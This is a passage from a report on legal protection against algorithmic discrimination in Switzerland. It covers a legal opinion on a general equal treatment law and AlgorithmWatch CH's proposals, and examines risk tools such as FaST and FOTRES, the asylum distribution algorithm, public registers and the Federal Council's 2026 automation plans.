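The Federal Commission against Racism and the Federal Commission for Women's Issues (CFQF in French) commissioned the legal opinion from Nadja Braun Binder, professor of public law in Basel, and Florent Thouvenin, professor of information law in Zurich. With two colleagues, they examined whether each rule in international law, the Constitution and federal statutes would apply to a discriminatory algorithm. They concentrated on race and gender, and on systems that learn from data. The opinion does not measure how many Swiss algorithms discriminate.

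Braun Binder and colleagues concluded that Swiss law does not sufficiently protect people against discrimination, whether by a human or an algorithm. In private law, only protection against gender discrimination at work is relatively well developed. Braun Binder told Swissinfo, "There is no legal vacuum, but protection is fragmented."

The preferred remedy in the opinion is a general equal treatment law that would bind authorities and private actors, whatever technology they use. Proceedings would be free unless the claimant abused them. The opinion also discusses adding a ban on discrimination to the principles of the Data Protection Act. This would take only a small amendment, but would stretch the Act beyond its purpose and add to the work of an already busy data protection commissioner.

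*Protection contre la discrimination algorithmique* (2025), by the commissions CFQF and CFR, recommends both changes and suggests mandatory tests before a system goes on the market.

The legal opinion supports the campaign's main demand but differs on several details:

| Issue | AlgorithmWatch CH | Braun Binder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by private actors | General ban | General ban |
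| Proxy variables | Extend the ban to cover them | Already a form of direct discrimination |
| Combined characteristics | Include them in the ban | More legal research needed |
| Burden of proof | Primarily on the accused | Shifts once the claimant makes discrimination plausible |
| Collective action | For affected people and civil society organisations | For specialised organisations |
| Private companies | Regular assessments and independent audits | Technical guidelines and an advice service |

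The outcome of a case could depend on whether using a proxy counts as direct or indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination disadvantages people because of a protected characteristic, while in indirect discrimination a neutral rule disadvantages one group much more than others. Many people classify the use of proxies as indirect, but Braun Binder and colleagues consider this a mistake, because a company could then evade the ban by replacing origin with surname. They would judge the system by its results, even if nobody can tell which variables it used.

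So far the Federal Supreme Court has accepted indirect discrimination only in gender cases. Krasniqi would therefore have a much better chance if a court treated his surcharge as direct discrimination. If judges followed the opinion, Parliament would not need to mention proxies in a new law, but an explicit rule would spare claimants years of waiting for a leading case.

The legal scholars are also sceptical of AlgorithmWatch CH's demand that companies be required to tell people about partly automated decisions. They question whether people read such notices and whether the benefit justifies the cost of examining every process in a firm. They would rather let people ask for the data and the logic behind a decision. This would cost companies less, but it helps only those who already suspect something, and the applicant in Bern did not. CFQF and CFR want to extend both the duty to inform and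 the right to ask, with different obligations for authorities and companies.

Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, the interior minister, told Swissinfo that she took the recommendations seriously and acknowledged that the opinion compelled the government to act. She spoke of making the role of algorithms in decisions more transparent and of implementing the AI Convention. She also said work had begun on a legal framework to close existing gaps, but left any changes in the law to the Federal Council and Parliament.

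None of this commits the government to a general equal treatment law. According to the legal opinion, the convention's non-discrimination duty does not require Switzerland to extend its existing protection. Parliament could therefore approve the convention and still leave Krasniqi without a clear claim against his insurer.

### Objections to a general ban

Existing Swiss law offers partial protection against algorithmic discrimination. The Disability Equality Act and the Gender Equality Act cover decisions by machines as well as people. Courts could also extend protection without a new statute by treating all discrimination as a violation of personality under Article 28 of the Civil Code. Braun Binder and colleagues see great potential in this approach, but they doubt that the Federal Supreme Court would take a step normally left to Parliament.

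The weaknesses also predate the AI debate. CFR (2025) notes that a United Nations committee criticised Switzerland's civil-law protection against racial discrimination in 2014, and that a Council of Europe commission did so in 2020. According to CSDH (2020), a Swiss human rights centre examined access to justice for victims of discrimination in 2016 and recommended improvements. A general equal treatment law would be technology-neutral, as economiesuisse prefers, so the federation's case against a special AI act does not apply to it.

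Freedom of contract is a more serious objection. Private parties can normally choose whom they deal with and on what terms. According to the legal opinion, a general ban would restrict this freedom considerably, but the restriction would be justified. The opinion does suggest limits on liability. Negligence could be enough for a court to order a company to stop discriminating, while damages might require intent. In a case of negligence, Krasniqi could therefore get a fairer premium in future but no refund.

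Insurers would still want to know which price differences they could defend. The legal scholars suggest listing legitimate reasons in the law, but say it is not yet clear from current research whether general categories are possible. Companies would probably face years of uncertainty while courts worked this out.

A general anti-discrimination law might also protect people less than its supporters hope. Germany has had one since 2006, but an open letter on behalf of 21 organisations, published by AlgorithmWatch (2023), still described major gaps in it.

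The remaining objection is that algorithms can reduce human bias. AlgorithmWatch CH agrees that they can, if the people who commission a system make fairness an explicit goal. Its cases show that algorithms have discriminated, but not that the officials or managers they replaced would have been fairer. If a ban led companies to replace an algorithm with a more prejudiced person, people would be worse off.

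An algorithm is also easier to test than a clerk. An auditor could send the insurer's model 1,000 pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in surname and compare the prices, but a clerk given the same applications would notice the test. Data protection is not necessarily an obstacle to testing, because private companies in Switzerland may process even sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they have an overriding interest in detecting discrimination.

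Companies that find a bias in their software cannot always correct it. Amazon reportedly discovered during a trial that its recruitment software was rejecting women's CVs, and its attempts to fix the fault failed. Other biases may go unnoticed, because Swiss data protection law requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing begins but does not require companies to repeat it regularly. A model that starts out fair could therefore begin to charge Krasniqi more a year later without anyone having to check.

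## Automated decisions by Swiss public authorities

Krasniqi can change insurers, but someone who feels unfairly treated by the tax or migration office cannot go to a different one. This is one reason AlgorithmWatch CH asks more of the state than of companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector*, a set of policy recommendations, gives two others: authorities have access to sensitive personal data, and their decisions often have serious consequences.

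Swiss law already holds the state to a higher standard than private companies. An authority needs a legal basis for its actions and must respect fundamental rights, including the constitutional ban on discrimination, which does not bind Krasniqi's insurer. The dispute over public authorities is therefore mainly about whether anyone can find out when an algorithm has led them to break these rules, and less about what they may do.

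The contrast with companies has limits, since a person with a bad credit score may also have little choice of lender. AlgorithmWatch accepts that private systems pose similar risks, and it sees great potential in automating authorities' routine work. Digitale Gesellschaft also wants stricter standards for the state. But *Position sur la réglementation des systèmes décisionnels automatisés* (Sommer, Lünenburger and colleagues, 2024) would let authorities classify the risk of their own systems, to limit bureaucracy.

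Pannatier's own recorded comments mention this subject only briefly, when she cites migration and policing as examples in her January 2024 criticism of the European rules. The papers that set out detailed demands for public authorities are unsigned.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The organisation's main cautionary example comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to create risk profiles and flag childcare benefit claims that might be unlawful. It then penalised many families on suspicion alone, as AlgorithmWatch CH recounts in its 2023 position paper. Officials wrongly ordered tens of thousands of families, many of them with low incomes or from ethnic minorities, to repay years of benefits. The debts pushed many into poverty, and the authorities placed more than a thousand children in foster care.

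The affair came to light in 2019, and data protection authorities later found the processing discriminatory. According to Sommer and colleagues, having more than one nationality had counted against families.

The algorithm flagged families as suspicious, and officials then demanded the money from them. A more accurate model would have flagged fewer innocent families, but it would not have stopped officials from treating suspicion as proof. The case therefore supports AlgorithmWatch CH's view that having a human in the process is not enough protection, though it does not show that Swiss authorities make the same mistakes.

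### Risk scores for offenders

Since 2018, justice authorities in the German-speaking cantons have used a common method for managing sentences according to risk. It includes a screening tool called FaST, which places prisoners in category A (no risk of reoffending), B (a possible new offence) or C (a possible violent crime), according to AlgorithmWatch CH's *ROS, Fall-Screening-Tool FaST* (2023), an entry in the Atlas of Automation. Officials can repeat the test, but a new result can only raise a prisoner's category, so retesting cannot correct a C given by mistake.

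The entry cites a report by the broadcaster SRF, based on a 2013 University of Zurich study. Only a quarter of the prisoners in category C committed further crimes after release, and only one in five of all released prisoners who reoffended had been in category C. On these figures, if 100 released prisoners reoffended, 20 of them would have come from category C and 80 from A or B. Another 60 people in category C would not have reoffended.

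These numbers are poor, but they may overstate the tool's errors. AlgorithmWatch CH reports a false-positive rate of 75 per cent. That term normally means the share of harmless people whom a tool wrongly flags, which could be much lower if most harmless prisoners were in A or B. Category B is also a warning, so the tool did not necessarily miss all 80. The developers released a new version in 2017, but nobody had reviewed it when the entry appeared in June 2023.

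FOTRES, another, far more detailed Swiss tool for predicting reoffending, uses up to 700 pieces of information about an offender, such as weapon use and honesty during therapy, and rates the risk from 0 to 4, as Allen reported for Swissinfo when the tool was new. Critics feared psychiatrists would rely on it too heavily. Otto Horbor, who was testing it, replied that clinicians used their own experience to make the final decision.

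In *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, Räz (2022) compared the tool with COMPAS, a much-criticised American equivalent, on criteria including accuracy, intelligibility and fairness. FOTRES did worse on some of them, and neither tool was satisfactory on others. Psychiatrists would not necessarily predict better without FOTRES. But a prisoner may want to dispute a score that depends partly on someone's opinion of his honesty, and he can do so only if he knows what went into it.

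### Two ways of choosing a canton

Switzerland distributes asylum seekers among its 26 cantons, largely in proportion to population. The State Secretariat for Migration (SEM) uses an algorithm to propose a canton for each person. Contrôle parlementaire de l'administration (2024), an evaluation by Parliament's administrative oversight body, included a commissioned study of this algorithm.

Herrmann, Zogg and Lutz (2024), in *Analyse des Algorithmus und seiner Nutzung zur Verteilung der Asylsuchenden*, explain how the algorithm distributes asylum seekers among the cantons. It compares how many people each canton has received with how many it should have, both in total and separately for certain nationalities, unaccompanied minors and medical cases. It then calculates how far sending a person to each canton would reduce the imbalances, and ranks the cantons. At the time of the study, minors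 and medical cases counted double, although the law does not provide for different weights.

In most cases the system proposes a canton in the asylum region where the person is already staying, if one ranks in the top three. Officials can override the proposal, and between March 2019 and June 2023 they overrode or corrected it in 62 per cent of the cases studied. They often had to, because the law requires SEM to consider relatives already living in Switzerland, which the algorithm does not do. Births and relatives explained almost half of the overrides. SEM had also decided some placements in advance, such as those of refugees arriving through resettlement programmes.

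These officials did not accept whatever the computer proposed, which counts against the fear that staff always defer to software. They also recorded a reason every time, but Herrmann and colleagues could not follow about a third of the reasons typed in the officials' own words. The documentation they received also left out important settings, such as the top-three rule. The justice department replied that the system records these settings and that the technical descriptions should include them.

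The Federal Council decided in May 2025 that the algorithm needed no additional transparency because SEM communicates regularly with the cantons, according to the EU asylum agency's summary, *Federal Council adopts position on Council of States report*. This communication may satisfy the cantons, but it doesn't help the asylum seekers SEM sends there. They can challenge the choice of canton only for violating family unity, according to case law reproduced by the legal database Omnilex. An asylum seeker who suspected that SEM had weighted nationality wrongly would have no ground for appeal, even with a full explanation.

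Since 2018 SEM has also been testing a different algorithm, developed by the Immigration Policy Lab at ETH Zurich and Stanford University and intended to improve refugees' chances of finding work. According to AlgorithmWatch CH's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023), the developers used data on where earlier refugees went, whether they found jobs, and their age, origin, gender and time of arrival. The program estimates a newcomer's chance of employment in each canton and looks for the best match. Placement officers decide whether to follow the recommendation.

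Beat Jans, the justice minister, defended the trial on the grounds that ETH Zurich expected markedly higher employment and therefore lower welfare costs. Hangartner (2020) presented simulations in which employment rose by 30 to 70 per cent. The simulations used past data, so they estimate what the method might achieve and do not measure the trial's results. In the Netherlands, where the authorities are testing the related tool GeoMatch, researchers at Utrecht University and the journalists of Follow the Money doubt the promised gains. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* reports their warning that the tool could discriminate.

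Using origin and gender to find someone a job is very different from using them to detect fraud. Still, if employers in one canton have rarely hired Eritrean women, the program may learn to send Eritrean women to other cantons. Each woman might benefit, but the employers' behaviour would go unchallenged. A published assessment could show whether this happens.

### Registers and impact assessments

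AlgorithmWatch CH can describe these systems because its staff looked for them. The organisation treats the Atlas as evidence of the problem, since civil society has to spend heavily to gather information that authorities could publish in a list.

It therefore wants a legally required public register at every level of government. Each entry would give the system's purpose, the underlying model, who developed it, who uses it and the results of the impact assessment. If publication would expose personal data, for example, the authority could give the full assessment to a supervisory body instead, but would have to note this in the register.

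The Dutch government now has such a register. In its entry, the prison service explains that software proposes where to place offenders but that an employee is always involved. Employees who depart from the proposal must give reasons, a rule meant to stop them from working around the algorithm. A critic could object that this makes agreeing with the software easier than disagreeing. In Switzerland, comparable details about SEM's algorithm became public only through a parliamentary inquiry.

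Swiss federal bodies must report records of their data processing to the data protection commissioner, who publishes them. The records include the purpose of the processing and the kinds of data, but they need not describe an algorithm or its effects on fundamental rights. The cantons have their own rules, and in 2023 they seemed to lack an overview of their own systems.

The proposed impact assessment has two stages. An authority first answers a short set of questions and can stop there if the answers reveal no warning signs. Otherwise it must write a transparency report on the risks and its measures against them. The more warning signs there are, the more the report must cover. A chatbot that gives opening hours would probably need only the first stage, while FaST would need both. AlgorithmWatch CH's *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector*, a ready-made tool for such assessments,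 came out in a revised version in December 2025.

For FaST, repeating the assessment during use would have meant checking the 2017 version against what happened to prisoners after release. The register could be harder to justify for small communes, because the definition of an ADM system includes simple rule-based programs and a village might have to list its fee calculator. Requiring only short entries for harmless systems would reduce the burden.

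Authorities could also set conditions when they buy software. AlgorithmWatch CH wants suppliers to analyse the risks to fundamental rights, show the analysis to the authority and take suitable precautions. It also asks authorities to look for alternatives to very large technology companies. An authority can keep control of software it buys. For SEM's algorithm, an outside firm wrote the code and then handed it to the justice department's own IT centre. FOTRES is proprietary, so an authority might need the owner's consent to examine how it works.

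### What Article 21 covers

Federal bodies also have a duty to inform people of fully automated decisions under Article 21 of the Data Protection Act, which did little for the applicant in Bern. They must label such decisions as automated, but they do not have to offer a human review where the law allows them to decide without first hearing the person.

All the Swiss systems described above leave the final decision to a person, so Article 21 generally does not apply. But in slides on the Canton of Geneva's website, Charlet (2024) warns that a decision can still be automated even when a person is involved.

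If Parliament extended Article 21 to partly automated decisions, as AlgorithmWatch CH suggests, SEM would have to tell asylum seekers that an algorithm had proposed their canton. Depending on the wording, they could also ask for an explanation. Swiss authorities must already give reasons for formal decisions, so asylum seekers would mainly benefit by learning what the software contributed.

The Data Protection Act would not directly help a prisoner with a C from FaST, because the cantons run the prisons and the Act does not apply to cantonal authorities, which have their own data protection laws. Prisoners would need either changes in cantonal law or new federal rules that also bind the cantons.

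Even professionals may not know when authorities use software. Swiss police have used the program Dyrias to assess how dangerous people are, and one study found that six in ten of those it flagged should have been rated harmless. The company disputes the results. Justyna Gospodinov, co-director of an organisation for victims of domestic violence, said she could not judge Dyrias because her staff did not know which cases it had been used in, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Swiss police automated crime predictions but has little to show for it*.

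A French law of 2016 requires authorities to tell people whenever an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them. In the parliamentary question *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, Forteza asked how the family benefits fund was applying this duty. Authorities usually send their decisions in writing anyway, so adding a sentence would take little work. Explaining each result would take more, especially with a tool as complex as FOTRES.

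### The Federal Council's plans of October 2026

AlgorithmWatch CH asks for more checks, while the government wants faster procedures. In October 2026 the Federal Council published a report on automation in the federal administration at the request of the Liberal member of parliament Andri Silberschmidt. The Council expects an ageing population and growing volumes of data to leave the administration with more work and fewer staff. According to ICTjournal's *Comment l’IA peut rendre l’administration fédérale plus efficace* (2026), it also expects automation to shorten waiting times and improve quality. There is not enough money to pursue every idea, so each department will take part in at least three projects.

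Netzwoche's *Wie KI die Bundesverwaltung effizienter machen soll* (2026) reports that the government examined more than 130 processes and chose five priorities. One of them, the examination of applications and cases, involves decisions about members of the public, while the other four (translation, data management, internal support and consultation between federal offices) mostly do not. Faster decisions could benefit applicants too, since people lose time and perhaps income while they wait for a permit.

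The Federal Council also adopted guidelines that require AI use to be human-centred, trustworthy and sustainable, according to Inside IT's *Bund beschleunigt Verwaltungsprozesse mit KI* (2026). AlgorithmWatch CH would agree with all three principles, and the government's plan to train staff partly meets another of its demands. But because the principles are so general, each office can decide for itself whether to tell an applicant about an algorithm or publish an assessment.

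The government has taken only a partial step towards a register. It will examine how to create and maintain an internal overview of the AI and automation systems that the Confederation develops, buys and uses. ICTjournal lists the aims as better information flow, shared solutions and easier steering, but not public scrutiny. An office that keeps a current list for itself could still publish most of it with little extra work.

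The main measures reported do not include notices, explanations, repeated assessments or conditions for suppliers. The bill on the AI Convention, which applies fully to public authorities, could make some of these compulsory. The legal framework for automation tools is still in preparation.

Staff shortages make that choice more urgent. An official with twice as many cases has half as much time to question each recommendation. The decision would still count as human, and the current Article 21 would not require the office to mention the software.
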